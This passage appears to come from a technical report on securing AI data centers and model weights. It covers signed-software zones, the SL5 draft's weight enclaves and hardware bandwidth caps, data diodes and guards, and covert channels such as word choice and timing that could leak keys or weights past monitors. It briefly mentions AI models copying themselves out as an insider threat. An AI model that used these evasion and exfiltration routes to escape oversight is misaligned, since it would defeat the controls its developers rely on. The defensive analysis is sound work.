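The job description given to the scheduler specifies which dataset the job will read and where it will save checkpoints. A program can therefore generate the rules for the zone boundary without anyone observing the traffic first. It can create the per-job zone on the accelerator network at the same time, and update both together.

A researcher could ask for more access than the job needs, so the program should work from templates. One template might let a training job read one approved dataset, write to its own part of model storage and send logs. The researcher fills in the names but can't add an internet connection. Security staff then review a few dozen templates instead of a million rules.

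However, the scheduler becomes as valuable a target as the firewalls at the Polish wind farms, and it accepts requests from many more people than a firewall does. It would be safer for the boundary devices to keep their own copy of the zone plan and reject any generated rule that would permit traffic the plan does not. With that check, an intruder who controlled the scheduler could still give one job another job's data, but could not open a new route out of the site.

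### Membership based on identity and signed software

A zone can also admit machines by what they are, whatever their address. This needs a hardware root of trust in each server and a service that checks its evidence. One version works as follows:

1. When a server arrives, staff record the public key that belongs to its security chip.
2. Each time the server starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware and system software that load.
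3. The server sends these hashes to the checking service, signed with the chip's secret key.
4. The service confirms that the key belongs to a listed server and that the software's publisher signed every component.
5. The service issues a certificate that lasts for perhaps a day, and the zone boundary accepts connections only from servers with a valid one.

With this method, a routine update requires no new boundary rule because the same publisher signs the new version. A replacement server joins when staff register its key, and a retired server loses access when its certificate expires. Staff could register the key during existing acceptance tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet in which every new or repaired server must pass a test for faulty hardware, lasting 2 to 2.5 hours, before it can run jobs. Checking keys and signatures would add very little to that test.

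During a maintenance train, the service has to accept both the old and the new release, or it would expel most of the cluster. After the train has updated every server, the service should stop accepting the old release. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall a release that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature.

A signature shows who approved the software, but the software can still contain mistakes. Signing also moves part of the risk to the people and machines that do it. At ByteDance's rate, staff would need to sign about 105 changes to code or data a day. They would almost certainly automate this, and an intruder in the signing system could then approve anything. The SL5 draft standard still restricts certain enclaves to signed code. RAND avoids much of the problem in an inference facility whose software stays fixed.

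### Slow boundaries around fast interiors

The simplest solution is to allow fast changes inside a zone but only slow changes to its boundary. The invented site's conduit table lists zones, protocols and limits, but not jobs, libraries or model versions, so researchers could restart the job 28 times in 10 days without making any row inaccurate. Meta similarly separated its software into two layers, but to keep jobs running rather than for security.

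The owner can then reserve industrial procedures for the systems that enforce the boundary, such as firewalls, storage permissions and the rules on network cards. There are few of these, so it is practical to test each change and require a second approval. The 11 patch states would be a burden for training code but seem reasonable for a firewall.

An incident at Meta shows why these systems should be updated more slowly. Gupta and colleagues report that a driver update overwrote settings in older network cards, each shared by several servers, and broke the isolation between servers on tens of thousands of machines. Rebooting and restoring the previous software did not fix the fault, and engineers spent weeks repairing the machines by hand. Meta used this isolation to stop one server from disrupting its neighbors, and the paper mentions no intruder. But if the cards had also enforced a security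 boundary, a routine update might have removed it.

A boundary that changes slowly restricts researchers. A team that wants its training job to call an outside service, for example, has to wait for a new conduit. A laboratory that needs such connections every week might do better to put exploratory work in a separate cluster without access to its most valuable weights.

### The container flaw of July 2025

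Updating software slowly inside the zone is also risky, because known flaws stay unpatched for longer. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a server's GPUs. NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz, the security company that found it, showed that a malicious container could escape its isolation and take control of the server. On a server shared by several customers, an intruder could then have read or altered other customers' data and models.

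Guo and Tomlinson list this kind of escape among the main risks of sharing hardware, without naming the 2025 flaw. A firewall around the computing zone gives little protection because the attacker may be a paying customer with permission to run containers, and the attack takes place inside the server. For the same reason, an intrusion prevention system on the network may detect nothing unusual, so the virtual patching that Musbah recommends would probably not help.

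The fix also has to be installed on the server, because the toolkit runs there, beneath the job. Restarting a job with new training code leaves the vulnerable version in place. If the flaw becomes public at a random moment, a plant with quarterly outages would leave it unpatched for about 45 days on average, and a plant with yearly outages for six months. A train that visits every server in eight days would reach each one in about four days on average, and an emergency train could be faster.

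Even a few days may be too long to leave a flaw unpatched. Guo and Tomlinson cite evidence that the average time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack has fallen since 2018. The draft gives the decrease as "more than 1,000" without a unit, so only the direction is clear. They add that AI helps attackers develop exploits faster.

NVIDIA also published instructions for switching off the affected feature. IEC accepts this kind of temporary measure when an owner can't install a patch, and it would have been sensible for an operator whose next train was days away. The urgency depends on who can submit jobs. A company that rents servers to strangers had good reason to interrupt its customers that day. The owner of the invented site, where a few known researchers run a single job from signed software, could more safely have waited until the next restart to switch the feature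 off and until the next train to install the patch.

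## The SL5 draft standard and its weight enclaves

An intruder who takes over a permitted program can pass every permission check. A cap on outgoing data, like the one on researchers' downloads in the invented site's zone plan, would still slow the theft of a large model. RAND included such a cap in its 2024 scale for protecting model weights. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, made it the last line of defense in a draft standard for the scale's highest level.

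### RAND's network measures at each level

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, including AI company staff and national security officials. Each of its security levels includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the main measures that affect the network.

| RAND security level | Where the weights may be | Network measures |
|---|---|---|
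| SL1 | Internal systems with access control and a log | Encryption on untrusted networks; a firewall that inspects application traffic |
| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops | Access only from the internal network or a VPN; a separate network for guests |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Devices authenticate before they join the network; restricted software interfaces to the weights |
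| SL4 | Isolated storage | Hardware limits on the output rate; special hardware for every external interface |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production | Strict limits on external connections; most communication disabled in hardware |

RAND combines isolation with zero trust. An organization has to reach a higher stage of CISA's zero trust maturity model at each level up to SL4. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers may know many unpublished flaws.

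From SL3 up, even authorized users can't read the weights directly. They go through an interface that might accept text and return only the model's answer. These interfaces are hard to design safely. Even a function that returns only one weight is unsafe, because a thief can call it once for every weight in the model. In a less obvious example from RAND, an engineer could extract the weights through a function that lets the caller choose the formula for scoring the model's errors.

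A limit on the output rate still works even if an interface has a flaw like this. RAND wants the limit in hardware because, from SL4 up, it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Some of the experts it interviewed thought rate limits were extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

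In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, later the draft standard's first author, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This was her own guess, because no laboratory had publicly stated its level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls and allows six to 12 months to implement them.

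### The draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1 of the draft. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition on 4 June but kept the version number. The group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This version therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip features. Like NIST's supercomputer guidance, it is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of controls.

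The draft assumes an attacker with the resources of a state operation, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues took the term SL5 from RAND, but besides theft of the weights they cover sabotage, loss of availability, and theft of research that would help a rival build a similar model. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

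The draft is mainly intended for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose model is worth more for internal work than for sale. The network in the draft has no publicly accessible components, so a company could not serve customers from it. RAND faced the same problem in 2024, when it exempted production weights from complete isolation and called for more research on how to protect them.

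### A network within a network

The outer *SL5 network* has no connection to any external network. It can include several data centers and offices, all in hardened rooms that follow US intelligence agencies' rules for sensitive facilities. Nobody may bring a wireless device into these rooms. Researchers work on this network, and AI models can run experiments on it in confined environments.

The *Weight Enclaves* are isolated subnetworks inside it for the most capable models and for every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning and inference on these models take place in an enclave. Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by a network.

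Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as air-gapped too, but they use the term loosely, because code enters an enclave and the model's answers leave it through managed connections to the outer network. The outer network's air gap isn't absolute either, because its sites exchange encrypted data over long-distance links. Someone outside the company would still have to get the weights across two boundaries, but only the inner one caps outgoing data.

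#### Code and outside data

An enclave runs only software that the company has tested, signed and put on a list of approved programs. This applies the deny-by-default rule of 62443 to programs. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so an engineer can't repair a training job by typing commands on a server. At ByteDance, engineers interrupted jobs about 105 times a day to change code or data. A company that makes that many changes would have to test and review them very quickly, or make fewer.

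The draft lets researchers develop code in the outer network, where it can run in confinement before it has passed full human review. This should work for most experiments, but it helps less with a fault that appears only when the full model is training.

All data from outside the company first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for malware and for material designed to poison or manipulate a model. The software quarantines whatever it flags, and people review all of the quarantined data or a sample. The company records which version of the detector checked each file so that it can recheck the file when detection improves.

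This screening takes place while data are at rest, like the file checks in the invented site's transfer zone, and it has the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They still require the staging area and investment in detection research, and they list the problem among their main open questions.

#### Power and cooling

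Any system with network access to protected information must be inside the hardened rooms. This seems to rule out the usual connections to power and cooling equipment. If the building management system exchanges messages with the cluster manager, as in NVIDIA's design, it probably has to move into the protected area, and its vendor would lose remote access. Messages from an enclave to the plant would also count toward the cap on outgoing data. The draft lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question.

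### Encrypted links

Accelerators in an enclave have to encrypt the data they send each other, including over local links such as NVLink. The protection goes further than that of Ultra Ethernet's secure domains, because it extends into the accelerator, which must keep its server's main processor from reading sensitive data:

1. The data arrive in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the main processor from the memory it is about to use.
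3. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
4. It encrypts the results, and only then lets the main processor read that memory again.

An intruder who controlled the server's operating system would see only encrypted data. The accelerator must also refuse any program without a valid signature.

Signatures alone don't prevent every leak, because approved operations can leak data in combination. For example, one might copy weights into a results buffer and another might export the buffer. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or the owner could merge operations into larger programs and verify each program.

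Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators don't meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the main processor, and commercial designs generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models. They advise companies to approach chip makers early because new security features take years to develop.

Each link between two sites of the SL5 network needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second encrypts the output of the first, so the traffic stays protected if one product has a flaw. Both have to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment. Enclave traffic that leaves the hardened area also needs physical protection, such as armored pipes and alarms, even when it is encrypted.

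Government contractors can buy encryptors certified to a higher standard than commercial ones. The draft leaves open whether commercial encryptors are good enough and how to provide backups for encryptors that fail closed. Two such encryptors in series will stop the link about twice as often as one.

### The enclave boundary as a conduit

In 62443 terms, an enclave is a zone and its link to the outer network is a conduit. The draft doesn't use these terms, so the conduit entry below is an interpretation.

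| Direction | What crosses | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| In | Software | Testing, review and signature |
| In | Training data | Screening in the staging area |
| In | Prompts and requests | Authorized users and programs only |
| Out | Answers, measurements and results | Hardware cap on volume |
| Out | Transfers too large for the cap | Encrypted drives, under physical guard |

The cap applies whatever the data contain. An intruder could encrypt the weights and disguise them as answers, but the weights would still leave no faster than the hardware permits. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic, but the cap is meant to hold even if that monitoring fails.

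#### How long a theft takes

If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *R* bits a second, copying them takes at least

T = 8 × S / R

seconds. The table applies this to three caps. The middle column assumes that the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size.

| Cap | 1 TB of weights | The same weights, compressed | 1 MB of source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 9 days | 2.3 days | 0.8 seconds |
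| 1.6 Mb/s | 58 days | 14 days | 5 seconds |
| 100 kb/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 80 seconds |

The middle cap comes from an estimate of what users might need. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model produces 100,000 tokens a second for all its users together. A 16-bit number can identify any of 65,536 tokens, so the answers need 1.6 Mb/s. An intruder who sent weights in place of all the answers could take 1 TB in 58 days. Users would notice if their answers stopped, so a careful intruder would use only part of the capacity and take longer.

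An owner can also set the cap by deciding how long a theft should take. The hypothetical site in the zone plan has 2 TB of weights. To make copying them take two years, its owner would have to set the cap at about 254 kb/s, enough for nearly 16,000 tokens a second.

#### Other traffic that uses up the cap

The limit has to cover every exit from the enclave, including those that don't carry the model's answers. Sending out the invented site's 200 GB of daily logs would take 18.5 Mb/s, more than 11 times the middle cap, so most of the logs would have to stay in the enclave.

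Incoming data can also use up the cap, because TCP sends confirmations back. The invented site receives up to 10 TB of training data a day. If the receiver sends a 40-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,460 bytes, the confirmations come to 12.7 Mb/s. Larger packets would reduce this traffic. A data diode, which RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes in a design for SL5 facilities, would remove it.

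### When the outputs are too large

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* states this condition and requires other controls where it doesn't hold. In the example above, the model produces about 17 GB of answers a day, so 1 TB of weights is as much data as 58 days of answers. If a popular service produced 100 times as many tokens, its cap would have to be at least 160 Mb/s, and a thief could take 1 TB in 14 hours.

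RAND's experts may disagree partly because the same rate limit could go unnoticed in a research group but make a public service unusable.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the outputs. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, so one way is for the enclave to delete this reasoning and send only the answer. If nine tokens in ten are reasoning, the 1.6 Mb/s falls to 0.16 Mb/s, and stealing 1 TB takes 19 months instead of 58 days. Researchers who need to study the reasoning would then have to do so in the enclave.

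The enclave can also combine the results of many runs into a summary. Alternatively, the most capable model can send out only a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model in the outer network can carry it out. The weaker model may do this less well, so the company would lose some of the benefit of the more capable one.

Finally, a company can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. But the draft also calls for as little software as possible inside the enclave, and each system moved inside is another program an attacker might exploit.

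Compression could also help, although the draft doesn't mention it, because ordinary text compresses much better than encrypted weights. If compression cut the average token to 8 bits, the owner could halve the cap without slowing the answers, and a thief would need twice as long to steal the weights.

### Limits in use at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has limited outgoing bandwidth since May 2025. It introduced the limits with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic presents the limits as the most unusual of more than 100 security controls. It calls the limits preliminary and gives no figure for them.

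These limits apparently depend more on detection than the draft's cap does. Anthropic's security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. In 2025 the company expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. A hardware cap as Thiergart and colleagues describe it would slow the theft whether or not anyone noticed.

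Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data were leaving its systems, which helped its security team detect and respond to attacks. An industrial owner gets a similar benefit from filling in a conduit table. In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic says that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits are a step toward this.

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can operate some kind of limit while it serves customers, but not that the limit would stop a state, because ASL-3 excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders. The draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the caveat that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their contributions also don't mean that their employers plan to adopt the cap.

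### Training across several sites

The cap could make it impossible to train one model at several sites. Suppose two enclaves each hold a copy of a trillion-weight model and have to exchange 2 TB of gradients. At 1.6 Mb/s, a single exchange would take 116 days, while ordinary training needs one every few seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted drives. A courier who carries 2 TB a day moves an average of 185 Mb/s, which is enough capacity, but the delay between deliveries is a problem. If a step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps between daily deliveries, and by then the two copies of the model may differ greatly. The draft gives one example, labeled speculative, in which the sites train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for each attempt) and exchange gradients once a day.

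A fast encrypted link would avoid the delay, but a link that can carry gradients can carry the weights too. An attacker could also record the encrypted traffic for the whole run and wait for a flaw or a stolen key. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. They ask for evidence on this and say it could change the requirement.

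Until someone settles the question, a company that wants SL5 would have to plan on training each of its most capable models at one site. That would be hard to do with the power supply of a typical data center. Meta's cluster of 83,000 accelerators, for example, is at a site with 150 MW of power.

### Unset thresholds

The draft doesn't specify how low the cap should be. A company has to set it based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists specific thresholds as unresolved. A single figure would suit few companies, because a 1 Mb/s cap protects a 10 TB model for ten times as long as a 1 TB model.

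Without any threshold, however, a company could install a cap of 1 Gb/s, lose 1 TB in a little over two hours, and still claim to have a cap. A minimum theft time would be a better requirement than a maximum rate. The standard could require that stealing the smallest compressed copy still useful to a thief take at least as long as the model is likely to stay valuable. Companies would probably disagree about how small that copy could be and how long the model would stay valuable.

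### Secrets too small for a cap

A bandwidth cap gives almost no protection to small secrets. At 100 kb/s, a megabyte of source code can be sent out in 80 seconds, and a page describing a better training method takes far less. Such a page might save a competitor months of work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 attack vectors for this kind of theft and proposes a separate five-level scale for it. RAND points out that these insights can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

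Thiergart and colleagues try to protect research with the outer network's air gap, hardened rooms and staff vetting, which all make it harder to get small secrets out of the company. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and people who know a method can still carry it in their heads.

Encryption keys may be the most dangerous of the small secrets. A 256-bit key would cross a 100 kb/s boundary in less than three milliseconds, and a thief who had already copied an encrypted drive could then read the weights despite the cap. The draft therefore requires each accelerator to have a key store that its server can't read, and recommends that two people approve sensitive key operations.

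### Comparison with ISA/IEC 62443

RAND cites ISA/IEC 62443 as an example of a standard for a narrow field, which can be more concrete than a general framework, and places its own levels closer to that type. The two control connections differently. A 62443 conduit entry lists the permitted flows, but the standard's rules for restricted data flow do not limit the total volume of those flows.

This makes sense in a plant, where a single short command can open a valve, so limiting the amount of traffic would do little to stop an attacker. Thieves of model weights, however, need to move a very large amount of data, and they can hide it in a flow that the owner has approved. An owner who uses 62443 for an AI data center can add a volume limit to the policies in each conduit entry, as the plan for the invented site does.

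Some of the older rules apply to an enclave unchanged. The draft's encryptors fail closed, and an enclave that already had its data could keep training in island mode if someone cut its link to the outer network.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent sabotage. An attacker who wants to alter a model has to get data into the enclave, and a poisoned file or malicious update can be very small. For incoming traffic, the enclave depends on the same kinds of permissions, signatures and checks that a factory uses.

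## RAND's inference data center with one-way links

A trained model is easier to protect than one that is still changing. In August 2026 RAND published a design for a *secure inference data center*, a facility built only to run trained models. RAND intends it to meet SL5, the level it had considered unachievable two years earlier.

The design strictly partitions the system and uses data diodes and formally verified "cross-realm" protocols, which presumably govern messages between partitions. RAND intends these measures to keep the weights, the algorithms and the users' data secret and unaltered.

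*CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are laid out in a GPU's memory, gives a reason to start with inference. The weights stay the same across millions of requests, so a defense built around them doesn't have to keep changing. But companies usually run inference in many places, including rented and shared data centers, which leaves the weights more exposed. Running inference in a dedicated building removes most of that exposure, and the weights still stay the same, but the building can serve far fewer people.

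### How a data diode works

A typical data diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software it runs.

TCP doesn't work across a data diode because the sender waits for confirmations that never come. A proxy on the sending side therefore accepts the file over TCP, confirms it, and sends it through the diode in packets that need no reply. A proxy on the far side reassembles the file and checks its hash. It can't request missing packets, so the sending proxy has to include redundant data.

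The 2 TB of weights at the hypothetical site in the zone plan would fill about 1.37 billion packets of 1,460 bytes. If the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random, sending each packet once loses about 137,000 of them. Sending each packet twice reduces the expected loss to about 14 packets. Sending each packet three times reduces it to 0.0014, which means roughly one delivery in 730 would fail. Error-correcting codes can achieve similar reliability with much less redundant data.

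An owner can also make a link one-way through software settings, but this is weaker. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) compares a broadcast receiver that has no transmitter, a certified diode, and an ordinary connection with outbound traffic disabled. The receiver and the diode stay one-way even if the software is faulty, while the ordinary connection depends on correct settings. The intruders at the Polish wind farms had enough control to rewrite the firewall rules, but they would have had to visit each site to reverse a diode.

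### Plants send data out, weights have to stay in

A plant owner usually points the diode outward, so the office receives readings but can't send commands back. The drawback is that engineers can't change settings over that link.

The owner of model weights has to point the diode inward, so that requests and updates can enter and nothing can leave. An outward diode would let an insider or a malicious update send out all 2 TB of the weights.

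An inward diode stops theft over that link but leaves the facility open to sabotage. Srinivasan and Vasu list several attacks that could arrive through a one-way channel, including poisoned weights in an update, compressed files that expand until they exhaust the machine, and data that exploit a flaw in the program that decodes them. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, advertises that one-way links remove all attacks that depend on a return path. The claim is fair for remote control, because the intruder needs replies, but a malicious update can do damage without sending anything back.

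Srinivasan and Vasu propose verifying a digital signature before any other program processes the data, which requires trusting whoever holds the signing key. Their paper includes a proof that a remote attacker cannot reach their AI terminal, but the result depends partly on classifying a compromised broadcaster as a supply chain threat rather than a remote attack. That distinction would probably not matter to a hospital that received a malicious update from the broadcaster. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design, so they have an interest in its reputation.

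### Why one ranking of trust is not enough

Two models from the 1970s describe these opposite directions of flow. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrecy by letting a program read data only at its own level or below, and write only at its own level or above. Secrets can therefore move up to people with more clearance but never down.

The Biba model protects integrity by letting a program read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. Less trustworthy data therefore cannot corrupt anything more trustworthy.

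If an owner uses a single ranking for both confidentiality and integrity, with the weights at the top and the internet at the bottom, no data can move between levels. Where *L* is the level of a system, Bell-LaPadula permits data to flow from *a* to *b* only if L(a) ≤ L(b), and Biba permits it only if L(a) ≥ L(b), so both permit it only when the levels are equal. This also helps explain why NIST's four zones are hard to put in a single order.

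With separate rankings for secrecy and integrity, most systems can still exchange data with the outside world in at least one direction:

| | Low integrity | High integrity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low secrecy** | Copies of public web pages: in or out | Valve controllers: out only |
| **High secrecy** | Messages intercepted by an intelligence agency: in only | Model weights: neither |

A diode suits the valve controllers and the intercepted messages, because each needs traffic in only one direction. The weights are high on both rankings, but an inference service has to accept questions from less trusted sources, which Biba forbids, and send out answers calculated from the weights, which Bell-LaPadula forbids. Designers of secure systems usually handle such exceptions with a *guard*, a small trusted program that lets through one narrow kind of message.

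The rankings also depend on who makes them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and NIST's draft both describe the same trust dilemma among model owners, operators and customers, who would probably each rank the systems differently. A facility owned and used by a single agency avoids most of this conflict, though the agency may still have to satisfy the company that trained the model.

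### One query through the facility

This example, which may differ from RAND's own layout, illustrates how diodes and guards could support a two-way service. Data pass through the facility's intake partition, model partition and release partition in that order, with a diode on every link.

An intelligence analyst in another city wants a summary of a 20-page report:

1. Her computer signs and encrypts the report and her question. A relay server outside the facility sends them through a diode to the intake partition.
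2. The intake guard checks her signature against a list of permitted users. It extracts the text, converts it to tokens and discards everything else in the file, including formatting and embedded programs. It also attaches a tag that identifies the request and that the model partition can't forge.
3. The tokens and the tag cross a diode to the model partition. The model writes a summary, and the partition then clears its memory of the request.
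4. The summary crosses a diode to the release partition as a list of token numbers. The release guard checks that the tag is genuine, that nobody has used it before, and that the summary is within the length limit.
5. The release guard encrypts the summary for the analyst and sends it out through the last diode at the next scheduled time.

The relay server can't confirm that the request arrived, because nothing comes back through the incoming diode. If the analyst has no answer after a few minutes, she has to send the request again.

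Together the diodes form a loop, so the facility can communicate in both directions, but all traffic has to travel the same way around the loop and pass both guards. With an ordinary connection, an intruder who found a flaw in the intake guard could run commands on that machine and see the results. With the diodes, the results could leave only through the model partition and the release guard, disguised as an answer to a permitted request.

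Srinivasan and Vasu avoid this loop by putting the model in the user's terminal. Data arrive through a one-way channel, and results leave by an optical channel that only someone nearby can see. This removes the outbound network path, but every terminal then contains a copy of the weights that a thief could carry away, whereas a central facility can keep the weights behind one set of guards and walls.

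### What formal verification can prove

Formally verifying a component means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification for every possible input, not just the inputs someone tested. RAND recommends formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, as part of its "concept-to-circuit" methodology. RAND also wants the facility to have as few features as possible, which makes proofs shorter.

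In the example above, engineers might prove that the release guard never sends a message without a valid tag, never accepts a tag twice and never exceeds the length limit. They might also prove that the model partition keeps nothing from one request that could affect the next. These are modest properties of small programs, so the proofs seem feasible.

The model calculates every answer from its weights, so nobody could prove that the answers reveal nothing about the weights. Even a perfect proof about the guard would show only that data leaves in the permitted form.

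In relying on proofs, Srinivasan and Vasu also assume that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery, that the encryption is sound, and that the building is physically secure. A state attacker would look for the weakest of these assumptions, and the hardware is an obvious candidate because even a custom facility will probably buy most of its chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that the US Commerce Department map AI data centers' supply chains and discourage the centers from buying such components from China.

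### Leaks in permitted answers

An altered accelerator in the model partition could hide stolen data in legitimate answers. An accomplice authorized to use the service would then recover it. The table gives estimates of how quickly this could leak a 256-bit encryption key, assuming 500-token answers whose length is not used to encode the data.

| Where the thief hides the data | Bits per answer | Answers needed for the key | Possible remedy |
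|---|---|---|---|
| Time of release, in any of 1,000 milliseconds | About 10 | 26 | Release answers only at fixed times |
| Length of the answer, from 1 to 1,024 tokens | 10 | 26 | Make every answer the same length |
| Choice of words, with one hidden bit per ten tokens | 50 | 6 | None that is complete |

The altered accelerator might hide data in the choice of words by making the model write "big" for a zero and "large" for a one. The answer would still be correct, so the release guard would have no reason to stop it. A program could reword every answer before release, but this might introduce mistakes and leave some of the hidden data intact.

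The weights are much safer than the key, which should therefore stay out of the model partition as far as possible. At 50 bits per answer, a thief would need 320 billion answers to copy 2 TB, or about 50 years at 200 answers a second. The guard's limits on the length and number of answers also cap how much data can leave.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes signals hidden in timing, electrical or optical properties, and packet headers. It is meant to let an outside auditor check what a data center has been doing. Taps on every wire record hashes of all passing data, and the auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Hashes can't reveal a message hidden in the timing of packets, so the gateway has to remove it in transit. An inference facility could use a similar gateway against thieves, though it would not remove a message hidden in the text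 itself.

Diodes don't prevent distillation either, because it needs only the model's ordinary answers. A facility with a few hundred vetted users can at least limit how much each one asks, which is harder for a public service to do.

### Trusted hardware for ordinary services

Most commercial services can't work under these restrictions, so several companies are trying to protect models with confidential computing instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how hardware that isolates a running program could protect users' data and the model during inference. The service can then keep its ordinary two-way connections.

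OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a related standard, Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the weights stay encrypted until a server proves that it meets the model builder's conditions. The server requests a one-time challenge from a key broker. Its processor signs a report linking the challenge to the exact software running, and its GPU also signs if the builder requires it. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, then releases a decryption key that only that program can use.

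This method depends on the secret keys inside the chips. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and if an attacker extracts a key, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one. A diode contains no secret to extract, but it can't restrict the model to authorized users. The standard's public test suite also provides little information about real hardware, because it uses artificial evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks.

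*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes hardware custody of weights as "not a complete solution on its own". NVIDIA likewise relies on other measures to secure the network and storage outside the protected hardware. An owner could use confidential computing inside the model partition and diodes around it, although the extra software would make the facility harder to verify.

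### What the owner gives up

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use.

Limited connectivity prevents a model from freely searching the web or using outside programs. An AI agent might need 100 exchanges with other systems to finish a task. If each exchange took 10 seconds to travel around the loop, the travel alone would take about 17 minutes, and every exchange would have to pass the guards. The facility is better suited to tasks where the user can supply all the material at the start, such as summarizing a report or translating a document.

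Because the software is fixed, known flaws may stay in place for a long time. This is less dangerous than in a training cluster, because users can send only text. For example, to exploit the container flaw of July 2025, an attacker had to run a container on the server, which nobody outside the facility could do here. A flaw in how the model's software processes tokens would be more serious, since every user can send tokens.

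Restricted access makes repairs slow. The invented training site replaced about 4.2% of its servers a month. At that rate, a facility that admitted repair staff only twice a year would lose about 23% of its servers between visits (0.958⁶ ≈ 0.77). To keep full capacity until the next visit, the owner would have to install about 29% more servers than the service needs. Inference servers may fail at a different rate, but accelerators are expensive, so spare capacity would still be a substantial cost.

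RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a very similar facility as "delay-tolerant" and "intermittent". Comer works at RAND, and the constraints in the March slides closely match those in the August report, so the two probably come from related work. Emergency response is a surprising choice for such a facility, because emergency staff may be able to wait a minute for an answer but can't easily wait for a service that is sometimes unavailable. RAND may have in mind a system that has to keep its integrity during a cyberattack, which an emergency service would value.

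Arms control is another possible use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could monitor inference more easily if the weights stayed in a few secure places. *AI Security Priorities* also suggests that hardware custody could support international verification. Inspectors would need access to a building designed to keep people out, so the parties would have to agree on that access before construction.

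### Whether anyone could build it now

RAND says proven technologies are enough to build the facility today, and recommends that interested organizations start detailed design and prototyping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is much more cautious. Citing RAND's own 2024 work, it warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

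The two estimates are compatible if the estimate of many years applies to an ordinary AI company with researchers, training runs and frequent releases, all of which RAND's new design leaves out. The design may also depend less on new chips. The SL5 draft standard calls for accelerators with security features that current products lack, but the owner can perhaps accept weaker protection inside the model partition if everything in it stays behind diodes and guards.

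Diodes and verified software have a long record in other fields, but someone still has to combine them with thousands of accelerators and show that the result is usable. No outside reviews of the design seem to have been published in the two months since the report appeared.

### A data center designed as a factory

This design resembles an industrial plant more closely than the other designs for the computing side of an AI data center do, because its software rarely changes, its traffic takes a few known forms, and hardly anyone needs to enter. An engineer could list every permitted flow on one page and expect the list to still be accurate a year later.

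The resemblance is mostly deliberate. Comer and Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method in which analysts start from the losses an owner wants to prevent and work out what each controller in the system must and must not do. They mapped the steps of the process on a generic architecture, then aggressively cut unnecessary steps and features. They say thinking of the data center as a "factory" helped them make choices without committing to a particular architecture.

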